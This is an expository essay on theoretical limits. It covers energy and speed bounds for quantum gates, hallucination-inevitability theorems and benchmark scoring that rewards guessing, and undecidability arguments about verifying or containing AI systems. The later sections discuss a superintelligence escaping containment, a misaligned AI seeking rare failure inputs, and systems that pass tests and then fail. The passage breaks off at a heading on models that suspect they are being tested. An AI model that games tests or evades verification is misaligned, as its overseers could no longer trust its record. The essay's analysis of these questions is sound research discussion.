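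This doesn't contradict the theorem about sharing, which didn't cover helper qubits and also counted damage to the pulse as error. Ikonen and colleagues counted only errors in the qubits. The pulse still has to contain thousands of photons whenever it acts, but the new scheme shows that the machine need not discard them afterwards. In some early arguments about ordinary computers, people had also confused the energy a step uses with the energy it wastes.

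Gea-Banacloche, who had helped to prove the theorem about sharing, later checked the scheme with Shanon Vuglar. They showed mathematically that the ideal helpers leave a particular pulse state unchanged, and that a NOT gate made with this state has the smallest possible average error. In one simulation, a pulse of 25 photons lost one to an atom, and after about 50 helpers it had recovered to 24.7 photons in an almost pure state. Even a pulse that started with the opposite phase ended up in the same state.

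They had expected imperfect helpers to spoil the pulse. If the helpers have a preparation error of λ, the average error of the next NOT gate is about

π/(6n̄) + λ × 13π/(48n̄).

With 5,000 photons and a λ of 10^-4, the first term is about 10^-4 and the second is less than 2 × 10^-8. The imperfect helpers leave the pulse in a mixture of two states, but both states have nearly the right strength and phase, so both turn the qubit by nearly the right angle. They wrote that, "contrary to our expectations", the repaired pulse was almost as good as one repaired with perfect helpers.

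The scheme has the same weakness that Itano pointed out in the original estimates. Both analyses use a model with a single mode, which suits only an atom strongly coupled to a cavity. In free space the atom would also emit in other directions, and the pulse couldn't recover those photons. Vuglar and Gea-Banacloche think that qubits confined to narrow waveguides or superconducting circuits might come close to this model, but say that a full treatment of the light is still needed. Steering a pulse from qubit to qubit may also use energy that the calculations leave out. The scheme avoids the minimum energy per gate in theory, but how much energy it would save in a real machine is unknown.

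### From one gate to a whole computation

Recent work on the energy of quantum computing mostly assumes that every gate gets a fresh supply of energy. Stevens and Deffner (2026), in *Energy-error tradeoff in encoding quantum error correction*, simulated gates whose errors come from quantum fluctuations in the control field. At high energies the average gate error was again inversely proportional to the energy. They then counted the gates in several error-correcting codes, which spread one logical qubit over many physical ones. With equally precise gates, one operation on a seven-qubit repetition code takes 16 times as much control energy as the same operation on an unencoded qubit.

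A larger code corrects more errors but also has more gates that can fail. Stevens and Deffner found that, for a fixed rate of outside noise, the energy at which each code starts to outperform the next smaller one grows exponentially with the size of the code. The number of errors also depends on how the gates are connected. Of three circuits that prepare the seven-qubit code using the same number and types of gates, the one that passes information along a chain from neighbour to neighbour made considerably more errors at intermediate energies.

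Tao, Guţă and Adesso (2025), in *Trade-off between complexity and energy in quantum phase estimation*, found that allowing some gate error can reduce the total energy a procedure needs. The procedure they studied measures an unknown quantity by applying the same gate repeatedly. Weaker pulses save energy on each gate, but the procedure then needs more gates to reach the same precision. The total energy is the energy per gate times the number of gates, and it can be lowest at some error above zero. Tao, Guţă and Adesso note that this formula no longer holds if gates share or recycle energy, as they would with restored pulses.

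### A limit on speed that leaves a way out

Restrepo Gaviria and Woods (2026), in *A Square-Root Barrier to Quantum Gate Speed under Linear Coupling*, prove that the speed of a gate, a related quantity, can grow only as the square root of the energy when a pulse is connected to a qubit in the usual way. A hundred times the energy then allows at most ten times the speed. The general laws of quantum mechanics would allow the speed to grow in proportion to the energy.

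That usual connection is a linear coupling, in which the push on the qubit is proportional to the amplitude of the light. The energy of the light is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the push grows only as the square root of the energy. The proof makes this precise for a quantum pulse. It bounds how fast the probability of any measurement result on the qubit can change, and then works out how long the required change must take. In units where ħ is 1,

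ω_gate ≤ (4π/D) √(C_g C_fld E).

Here ω_gate is 2π divided by the duration of the gate, and E is the total energy above the lowest possible. The other three symbols correspond to assumptions:

- D measures how different the qubit's states before and after the gate are, and it must be greater than zero.
- C_g measures the strength of the linear coupling, with more weight on low frequencies, and must be finite.
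- C_fld limits the energy of the light during the gate to a fixed multiple of E.

The pulse can be in any state, including a squeezed one, and can become entangled with the qubit. The theorem therefore settles a question about squeezing and speed that is similar to the one Gea-Banacloche had left open about squeezing and accuracy. It does not bound gate error, because a pulse could change the qubit quickly by the required amount and still perform the wrong gate.

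An engineer might try to get round the formula by rebuilding the machine with a stronger coupling whenever the energy goes up. Restrepo Gaviria and Woods address this with two further theorems about families of machines. Both define speed relative to a reference time for each machine, so speeding up everything at once doesn't count as progress. Both also require the limits on D and C_fld to be the same throughout the family. The first theorem also assumes that the lowest energy of the coupled system doesn't fall without limit. The second instead assumes that there are quiet periods outside the gate when the pulse has little effect on the qubit, and that the coupling doesn't shift towards ever lower frequencies. Restrepo Gaviria and Woods describe tests that would in principle measure how quiet those periods are, such as the chance that a simple detector picks up a photon.

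They also searched numerically for the fastest machines that satisfy the conditions of the second theorem. Over a 64-fold range of energies, the speed grew as the energy to the power 0.51 and was roughly a sixth of the proven maximum. Squeezing the pulse changed the speed by less than 0.9%. Woods used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to refine and extend the theorems and their proofs, and checked all of those arguments himself.

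A nonlinear coupling can avoid this limit. In 2024 Woods designed a theoretical quantum computer in which a squeezed control interacts with each qubit only within a narrow range of the control's phase. Its speed can grow as a power of the energy arbitrarily close to 1, so a hundred times the energy can give almost a hundred times the speed. The new theorems show that squeezing isn't enough when the coupling is linear, a question the 2024 design had left open. Woods had already shown that without squeezing, the design's speed also can't grow faster than the square root of the energy. The faster gates therefore need both a squeezed control and a nonlinear coupling, and the two physicists say that building such a coupling is the next technological step.

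This limit is well stated because they checked the faster design against their own assumptions. The design satisfies the conditions on stability, field energy and change of state, along with versions of the other two adapted to its different interaction. It breaks only the assumption of linear coupling, so the limit depends on that assumption, and the others don't rule out the faster design. Gea-Banacloche's example of the interaction that never switches off tested one of his premises in the same way, but he had no such test for the single-mode model that Itano attacked. Engineers can't beat the square-root limit by designing better pulses for the existing coupling.

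## How much error the hallucination theorems force

The bounds on quantum gates give the amount of error that remains at a given energy, but most theorems about hallucination give no such figure. Those based on the diagonal argument prove that a language model errs somewhere, but not how often. Another family bounds the error rate, but only for models at an early stage of training. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so that the bound no longer applies. How much error is still unavoidable then depends a good deal on whether "I don't know" counts as an error.

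### A single mismatch is enough

Xu and colleagues compare a language model with a ground truth that fixes one correct output for every input. The model learns from one example after another, and each step of training leaves it in a new state. It hallucinates, in their sense, if it gets at least one input wrong in every state. The definition covers both a model that makes one mistake in each state and a model that is always wrong. It contains no probabilities, so the theorem implies nothing about how often a model is wrong.

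In their proof, Xu and colleagues choose the ground truth only after the model and its training procedure are fixed. In discussing models that refuse questions, they explain that a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, some ground truth makes that answer false. Put that way, the result is hard to dispute, and it applies to any computer program that answers questions it has not seen before, not just to language models.

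They also prove that models err on infinitely many inputs. The proof numbers the models and the possible inputs, then makes the correct output for input number *i* different from the outputs of the first *i* models. Model number *k* therefore errs on every input from number *k* onwards, but *k* can be enormous. A model that answers the first billion inputs correctly must come after place one billion in the list, because the first billion models all get input number one billion wrong. Those billion inputs might include everything that anyone ever asks.

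Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Recalling a birthday or the title of a dissertation takes very little computation, so the theory doesn't cover some of the most familiar hallucinations. Yet they claim as a direct corollary that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as databases or human control. That may be good advice, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because the theorem applies equally to a model that makes one mistake in a trillion decisions.

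### How rare the errors can be

Suzuki and colleagues replied that the probability of such errors can be as close to zero as one likes. Their proof has three conditions:

- The training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs that the model will later receive.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (They say that it would essentially be enough if the most common answer to each input were.)
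- There are enough examples.

They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and do not even assume that a computer could calculate the ground truth. The program in their proof stores every training example, returns the stored answer when an input matches one, and otherwise returns a blank. As the examples accumulate, the chance that the next input is new shrinks towards zero, although infinitely many inputs always remain unseen.

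This takes an impractical amount of data. Suppose that people write with 27 characters, the letters and a space, and that just under one input in 200 is longer than 20 characters. By Suzuki and colleagues' formula, being 99% sure of a hallucination probability below 1% requires about 1.7 × 10^34 examples. A cleverer program wouldn't solve the problem, because they prove that without assumptions about language, the data any method needs also grows exponentially. For any training method with too few examples, there is a ground truth and a distribution of inputs for which the model errs at least half the time on average.

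The memoriser is a counterexample showing that the diagonal argument doesn't imply a minimum frequency of hallucination, which is all the reply required. They don't offer it as an estimate of what real models need, because real language has patterns that a model can learn. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm, which could still be very hard to fix. Their condition on the inputs also matters in practice, since users can ask about things that the training text rarely or never covers.

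### Why a model that matches its text has to guess

Kalai and colleagues study the base model, which is the model developers have after pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. The researchers assume that this text contains no errors, which makes the task easier than it really is. They then divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E, and ask how often the model generates an error.

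Their answer uses a link to classification. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to sort them. Any base model can serve as the classifier if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the classifier gets a share *c* of the test wrong, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

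err ≥ 2*c* − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements the classifier accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution. The proof needs much less than full calibration, which for a weather forecaster would mean that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

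The bound follows in a few steps:

1. Let *r* be the share of the training distribution that the classifier rejects and *a* the share of the possible errors that it accepts. Since the test is half valid statements and half errors, 2*c* = *r* + *a*.
2. Every error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors with a total probability of at least *a*.
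3. The model gives the rejected statements a total probability of at least *r* − δ. The valid ones among them can account for no more than |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder goes to errors.
4. Adding the accepted and rejected errors gives at least *r* + *a* − |V|/|E| − δ, which is the bound.

So a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will generate errors, unless it departs from the statistics of its training text. Pretraining discourages that departure. If the accepted statements had too much or too little probability as a group, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve the model's score on its training objective, and δ is the rate at which the score would begin to improve. A well-trained base model should therefore have a small δ. Calibration doesn't imply knowledge, though, because a model that gives every statement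 the same probability has a δ of zero.

Some of the errors that this bound forces come from a weak design and disappear with a better one. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" if the only clue is a pronoun earlier in the sentence, so on an even mix of the two cases it is wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

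### If 20% of birthdays occur once

Birthdays are harder for a model than spelling because they follow no pattern. The bound for such arbitrary facts depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new.

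Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, another birthday statement drawn from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday isn't in the text. The source would give a date for that person, so a model that matches the source also gives one. But the model has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

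Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for chance. With *N* statements, and with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For 100 million statements, the bound is about 0.18 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. A calibrated model can provably keep the rate down to about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound is much weaker for small samples. With a million statements and the same share of statements that appear only once, it is only about 8%.

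The percentage applies when each question is asked as often as it comes up in the text, where famous people appear far more often than others. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

### What abstention does to the bound

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so a model that always abstains has an error rate of zero. A program could also avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and abstaining on everything else. Kalai and colleagues use this second example to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

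The inequality still holds for such a program. In the birthday example, setting the error rate to zero gives a δ of at least 0.18, so a model that never gets a birthday wrong must depart from the statistics of its text by at least 18 percentage points. This does the user little harm, because the people who wrote the text knew the dates they were giving, and a model that doesn't know them has no good reason to imitate how seldom those people wrote "I don't know".

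Matching the training text is different from the kind of calibration users care about, which is whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A model that abstains when it is unsure can be well calibrated in this second sense even if its output differs greatly from its training text. The statistical theorem requires only the match with the text, so developers can give up that premise without giving up honesty about uncertainty. People who took the theorem to mean that all language models must state falsehoods had overlooked the option of abstaining, much as early estimates of the energy needed for computing left out Bennett's way of clearing a record.

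Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's summary of their work that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anybody could find. A model can't answer those questions correctly, but it can avoid making false statements about them.

### Definitions that treat silence as failure

A theorem can show that hallucination is inevitable even for models that abstain only if it counts abstention as some sort of failure. Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts it as hallucination, because "I don't know" differs from the correct output. Their discussion, however, says that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Two later papers extend the claim of inevitability, and their results follow mostly from how they define their terms.

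Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, treat a language model as a program that assigns probabilities to outputs. They measure one kind of hallucination by the total probability the model gives to wrong outputs. In their version of the diagonal argument, they take the model's most likely output on a certain input and define every other output as correct. Each question therefore has exactly one wrong answer, unlike a question about someone's birthday, which has only one right answer.

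The guaranteed error can be tiny. The most likely of |Y| possible outputs has a probability of at least 1/|Y|, and the theorem guarantees only that much chance of error. With 365 possible dates, that is 0.27% on one question. If the possible outputs are all 20-character strings over a 27-character alphabet, it is about one in 4 × 10^28. If outputs can be any length, the theorem guarantees no fixed minimum chance of error.

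Shi and colleagues' other two arguments use a different measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The first is about predicting whether programs halt. If a model gave more than half its probability to the right answer for all but finitely many programs, someone could add a table of the exceptions and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The second is that a model of limited size can't reproduce a random string too long for it to store. They compare this to reciting a given paragraph of a novel word for word.

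Both conclusions hold when a model gives an answer, but the measure doesn't distinguish an honest refusal from a confident false answer. A model that always responds "I can't tell" assigns the correct answer zero probability, so its hallucination score is infinite. Yet Shi and colleagues themselves recommend "principled abstention" when a question exceeds what a system can compute.

They also claim to prove that retrieval, in which a model looks things up in an outside source, removes hallucination completely. They model the source as an oracle that returns the correct answer to every input, so a program that copies it makes no errors by definition. Real databases are incomplete and contain mistakes. In their experiment with invented scientific facts, retrieval was about 98.6% accurate, and it scored 76.5% in a test with 15% noise in the data.

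Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes the parts of a language model as bidders in an auction, each with its own knowledge. The theorem states that no model can have all of four properties on a "non-trivial" query, meaning one for which at least two parts hold different relevant knowledge:

- Truthfulness, which means that each part does best by representing its own knowledge accurately.
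- Conservation of information, which means that the parts' "information contributions" add up to zero.
- Revelation of the relevant knowledge that the model has.
- Optimality, which means that the response is the best that this knowledge allows.

Only the first of these resembles what people mean by not hallucinating, and it concerns the incentives of the parts, whereas users care about whether the final response is true. Karpowicz also defines the cost of a hallucination as the distance between a response and the complete truth, so leaving something out counts as well as making something up. In his example, someone asks for the outcome of talks between two countries, and the model knows only that they were discussing a trade agreement. It could say so and add that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, but objects that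 it may seem irritating and unsatisfying. A user worried about hallucination would probably be content with it.

In one of Karpowicz's theorems, conservation requires the contributions of a model's parts to add up to zero. Karpowicz measures each contribution by the relevant information that the part adds to the response, so it can't be negative. If the parts' knowledge doesn't overlap, the contributions can add up to zero only if every part adds nothing. Such a model can't use its relevant knowledge at all, so conservation naturally conflicts with the requirement to reveal that knowledge. Users would lose nothing if a model violated conservation in this sense.

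Karpowicz acknowledges that his first proof makes the controversial assumption that the parts' knowledge is independent, and gives two more proofs that don't need it. These show that combining the parts' predictions creates more confidence than the parts had separately. That extra confidence can be justified. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, and two independent tests, each right 80% of the time, give the same answer. That answer is about 94% likely to be right. To tell whether a model's combined confidence is excessive, one has to measure how often its answers are correct.

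### Why exams reward guessing

A model can escape the statistical bound by abstaining, but models still guess after further training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare them. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

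They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain and score 0.

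| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Value of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Value of a guess that is 90% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On the factual test SimpleQA, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini but nearly three times as many wrong ones. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, their scores fall to −201 and −56, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both with 0.

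This calculation is simple and correct. The further claim, that hallucinations persist because developers train models to do well on such tests, is about how companies behave. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing can still raise its score when the search fails.

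### What measured guessing rates can test

The same SimpleQA results indicate how readily each model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to about 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini to about 33%. They abstained on the rest.

Neither rate could refute the diagonal theorems. A test has finitely many questions, so even a rate of zero would not rule out an error on some other input. No one could have predicted either rate from the theorems, because they are equally compatible with one error in a billion questions.

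The statistical bound does contain a rate, but it isn't comparable to these guessing rates. The bound applies to base models, and OpenAI tested finished ones, which have been through further training and can abstain. The bound also concerns wrong answers as a share of all questions, while the guessing rates leave out the questions that a model got right. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, so it is wrong on 3% of all questions. A model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on only 10% of the rest is wrong on 6%. Testing the bound would require a base model, a count of the facts that occur once in its training text, and a set of questions in the same proportions as that text.

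The figures show that two models from the same company can give nearly the same number of right answers yet differ threefold in how readily they guess. The newer model abstained far more often and lost few right answers as a result, so no theorem forced the older one to guess as much as it did.

### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains on every question has a guessing rate of zero but is useless, so a lower guessing rate has to be weighed against the correct answers lost by abstaining. Each abstention gives up the chance that the guess would have been right. For an unknown birthday that chance is one in 365, so the user loses almost nothing. For a multiple-choice question narrowed to two options it is one half, and a user who can check the answer may well prefer the guess.

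How much a model gives up also depends on how well it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it faces 60 questions on which it is right 95% of the time and another 40 on which it is right 40% of the time. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Abstain on the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Abstain on 40 questions at random | about 44 | about 16 | 40 |

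By abstaining on the hard questions, a model that can recognise them loses 16 right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones. If it can't recognise them, it loses about 29 right answers to avoid 11 wrong ones, and its remaining answers are no more reliable than before. The model that recognises hard questions still makes three errors, on questions where it was confident but wrong. It can avoid those by abstaining only if it raises its confidence threshold, which would also lose more right answers.

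Kalai and colleagues cite recent results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can therefore avoid errors by covering less. It is hard to judge how much less for open-ended requests, such as writing someone's biography, where a single false detail makes the whole response an error under Kalai and colleagues' definition. A cautious model can leave out details it is unsure of, but the biography may then contain little that the reader wanted to know.

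## What undecidability rules out when verifying an AI system

Verifying a system means establishing, by proof or testing, that it has a stated property. Several papers argue from the halting problem that nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe. They prove that no checker can give the right answer about every program. Developers need good evidence about the one system they plan to release, and they can choose to build a system that is easy to check. The theorems matter to developers only to the extent that they rule out this smaller task.

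### From halting to other behaviour

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, and these are usually easy to answer.

Take the property of never printing the word "attack", and suppose that somebody had a checker for it. That person could find out whether any program A halts on any input *w*:

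1. Write a program B that runs A on *w*, hides whatever A outputs, and then prints "attack".
2. Give B to the checker without running it.
3. If the checker answers that B never prints the word, A runs forever on *w*. If it answers that B does print the word, A halts.

No program solves the halting problem, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for other properties. A program that runs forever and outputs nothing either has the property or lacks it. If it has the property, B's last step must imitate a program that lacks it, and if it lacks the property, a program that has it. Whether B has the property then depends on whether A halts.

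### The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. In their version, B's last step harms people, so B harms people if and only if A halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm anyone, and none can block all the harmful runs while allowing all the others. They accept that a checker with a small error rate may still be possible.

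*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

This is correct but doesn't fully answer the argument, because Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input. Predicting even one machine is as hard as predicting all programs if that machine runs whatever it is given. CSER therefore adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to work on.

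Whether an AI will cause harm can be decidable even if the AI can simulate any program. In the proof, the simulation is harmless, and the harm comes from the operation that follows it. If a machine can run any program but cannot perform that operation, it is easy to prove that it never will, even though no general method can predict which of its programs will halt. But real harm rarely comes from a single operation that a designer could remove.

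Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the best known five-state program held the record, because it was still unknown whether about 40 others halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, even though no algorithm can settle it for every size.

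### Building only machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should prove a system aligned through the way they build it, rather than train an arbitrary system and then try to verify it. Developers would start with a few operations that they have proved to be aligned, combine them only in ways that preserve this property, and make sure that the result always halts.

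An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. If the input is *L* bits long, one could in principle check all 2^*L* possible inputs, but even 1,000 bits would require about 10^301 checks. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a "judge" function, which replaces any output it rejects with a default it accepts. The combined system's output then passes the judge's check on every input, whatever the network computes, and nobody has to inspect the network.

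Running the judge takes extra computing, and a default answer is often less useful than the one it replaces. An AI agent also calls a language model repeatedly, so it might run forever even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps.

Requiring every program to halt also excludes some programs that would always halt, as the diagonal argument shows. Suppose that a computer can list all the programs a restricted language allows, and that all of them halt. A program that takes a number *n*, runs the *n*th program on *n*, and adds 1 to its answer will always halt too. But it gives a different answer from the *n*th program on *n*, so it differs from every program on the list, and the language can't express it.

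Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restrictions of this sort. They argue that formal verification suits tasks like train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. But a limit on the number of steps doesn't restrict which subjects a system can work on. Every computer people have used on epidemics so far has had finite memory and limited time. An operator can also set the limit higher than any useful task requires.

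### Finite systems can still be too hard to check

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, check any one finite system, but objects that the search can take far too long. In the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Chess, for example, is finite, but no computer could examine all of its about 10^44 positions.

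Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives a simpler proof of hardness. For any logical formula, we can build a system that takes true-or-false values for the formula's variables as input and does harm if those values make the formula false. The system is safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is always true. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations to check, and no known method is fast for every formula. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP.

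The theorem covers only error tolerances smaller than the lowest possible nonzero error rate, so it doesn't support Yao's claim that the result also applies to error rates that matter in practice, such as one in a billion. If the input has 30 bits and all inputs are equally likely, failing on a single input gives an error rate of 1/2^30, which is already below one in a billion. For larger inputs, the range of tolerances the theorem covers is even smaller. The theorem therefore applies to a demand for perfection or something extremely close to it, but not to a one-in-a-billion tolerance for any system with inputs of realistic size.

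Another of Yao's theorems is that safe neural networks take up zero volume among all possible ones, so training will almost never find one. Yao supports this with a simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 of which (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. If such policies had zero volume, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. The simulation used simple linear policies rather than networks, but its result, if anything, counts against the theorem. Developers also don't choose systems at random, and a filter like Melo and colleagues' makes every output acceptable to the judge, whatever network the filter is attached to.

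### Who chooses the system

Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the unusual situations that ordinary use rarely produces, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, since an attacker can choose the input. But the hardness theorems are about the systems that are hardest to verify, and the developer chooses which system to build. A theorem that some systems are too hard to check doesn't apply to one that the developer designed to be easy to check.

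Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI which rewrites itself won't stay as its developers designed it. He proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next update will preserve a given safety property. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing, which would rule it out for any general AI.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Let the safety property be that the system answers every input, and consider an update rule in which the new version first computes the old version's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the new version runs forever. Otherwise, it gives the old version's answer to the actual input, plus 1. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions because it removes the property from some programs that had it, such as one that always answers 0. But a system that starts by answering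 1 to every input will answer 2 after one update, 3 after the next, and so on. Adding 1 to a positive number never gives 0, so every later version will also answer every input. This proves that the system will always keep the property, even though nobody can predict the rule's effect on every program.

Today's large neural networks are harder to verify because nobody designed them to be easy to check. Großmann cites proofs that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for one common kind of network, and harder still for one kind of transformer, the design behind language models. These are also worst-case results, but a verifier who knows nothing useful about a network's structure has little reason to expect an easy case.

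The developer also loses control of the choice when an AI writes programs for other people to run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether each program may run. No program may ever "open the safe", which stands for some forbidden operation. Anyone who sees a program open the safe has proof that it broke the rule, but watching it run for a thousand steps without doing so doesn't prove that it never will.

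The gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether even a short, readable program is safe. Pérez-Acle's example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. But the gatekeeper can refuse the program, and hardly anyone will be worse off without it.

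Several real systems reject programs in doubtful cases. The Linux kernel's verifier admits small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, only if it can prove them safe. In proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must attach a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Pérez-Acle proves that any such gatekeeper must reject some safe programs, including one only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code. This program searches for a proof that the gatekeeper would admit it, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. A reliable gatekeeper never admits the program, so the program never takes that action and is therefore safe.

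How many useful programs a gatekeeper turns away depends on its method. Pérez-Acle tried several on very small programs and machines:

- Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, methods that never make a mistake could certify 98.2% as either safe or unsafe.
- A crude rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.
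- In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status he could establish.

Pérez-Acle concludes that undecidability rarely obstructs the checking of ordinary programs but always obstructs the checking of programs written to exploit it. He warns that random programs don't show how often AI-written code would cause this problem. A time limit makes every program checkable, but a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. To be right about that program, the gatekeeper has to use roughly the whole time limit. Running the program in an isolated environment and blocking the forbidden operation takes no longer.

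### What a clean test record shows

Most evidence about trained AI models comes from testing. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and then fails catastrophically on another input. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of systems, each of which fails just beyond the latest test. In both proofs, the bad system was built to fit tests already chosen. If a tester instead draws tests at random after the system is fixed, the results can put an upper bound on how often the system fails.

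Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives. The chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

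| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |
| 3 billion | one in a billion |

Testing can never show that a system's failure rate is zero, and showing that the rate is very low takes a great many tests. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from powerful systems, and notes that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days at that rate. Running 3 billion tests at the same speed would take about 35 days. That might be feasible if a computer could recognise every failure, but not if a person had to judge each answer.

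The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If one kind of request makes up 1% of real use but never appears in the tests, the system could fail on every such request and still pass every test. Getting only the proportions wrong is less serious. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, and the limit becomes 30/*n*.

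### When an AI model suspects a test

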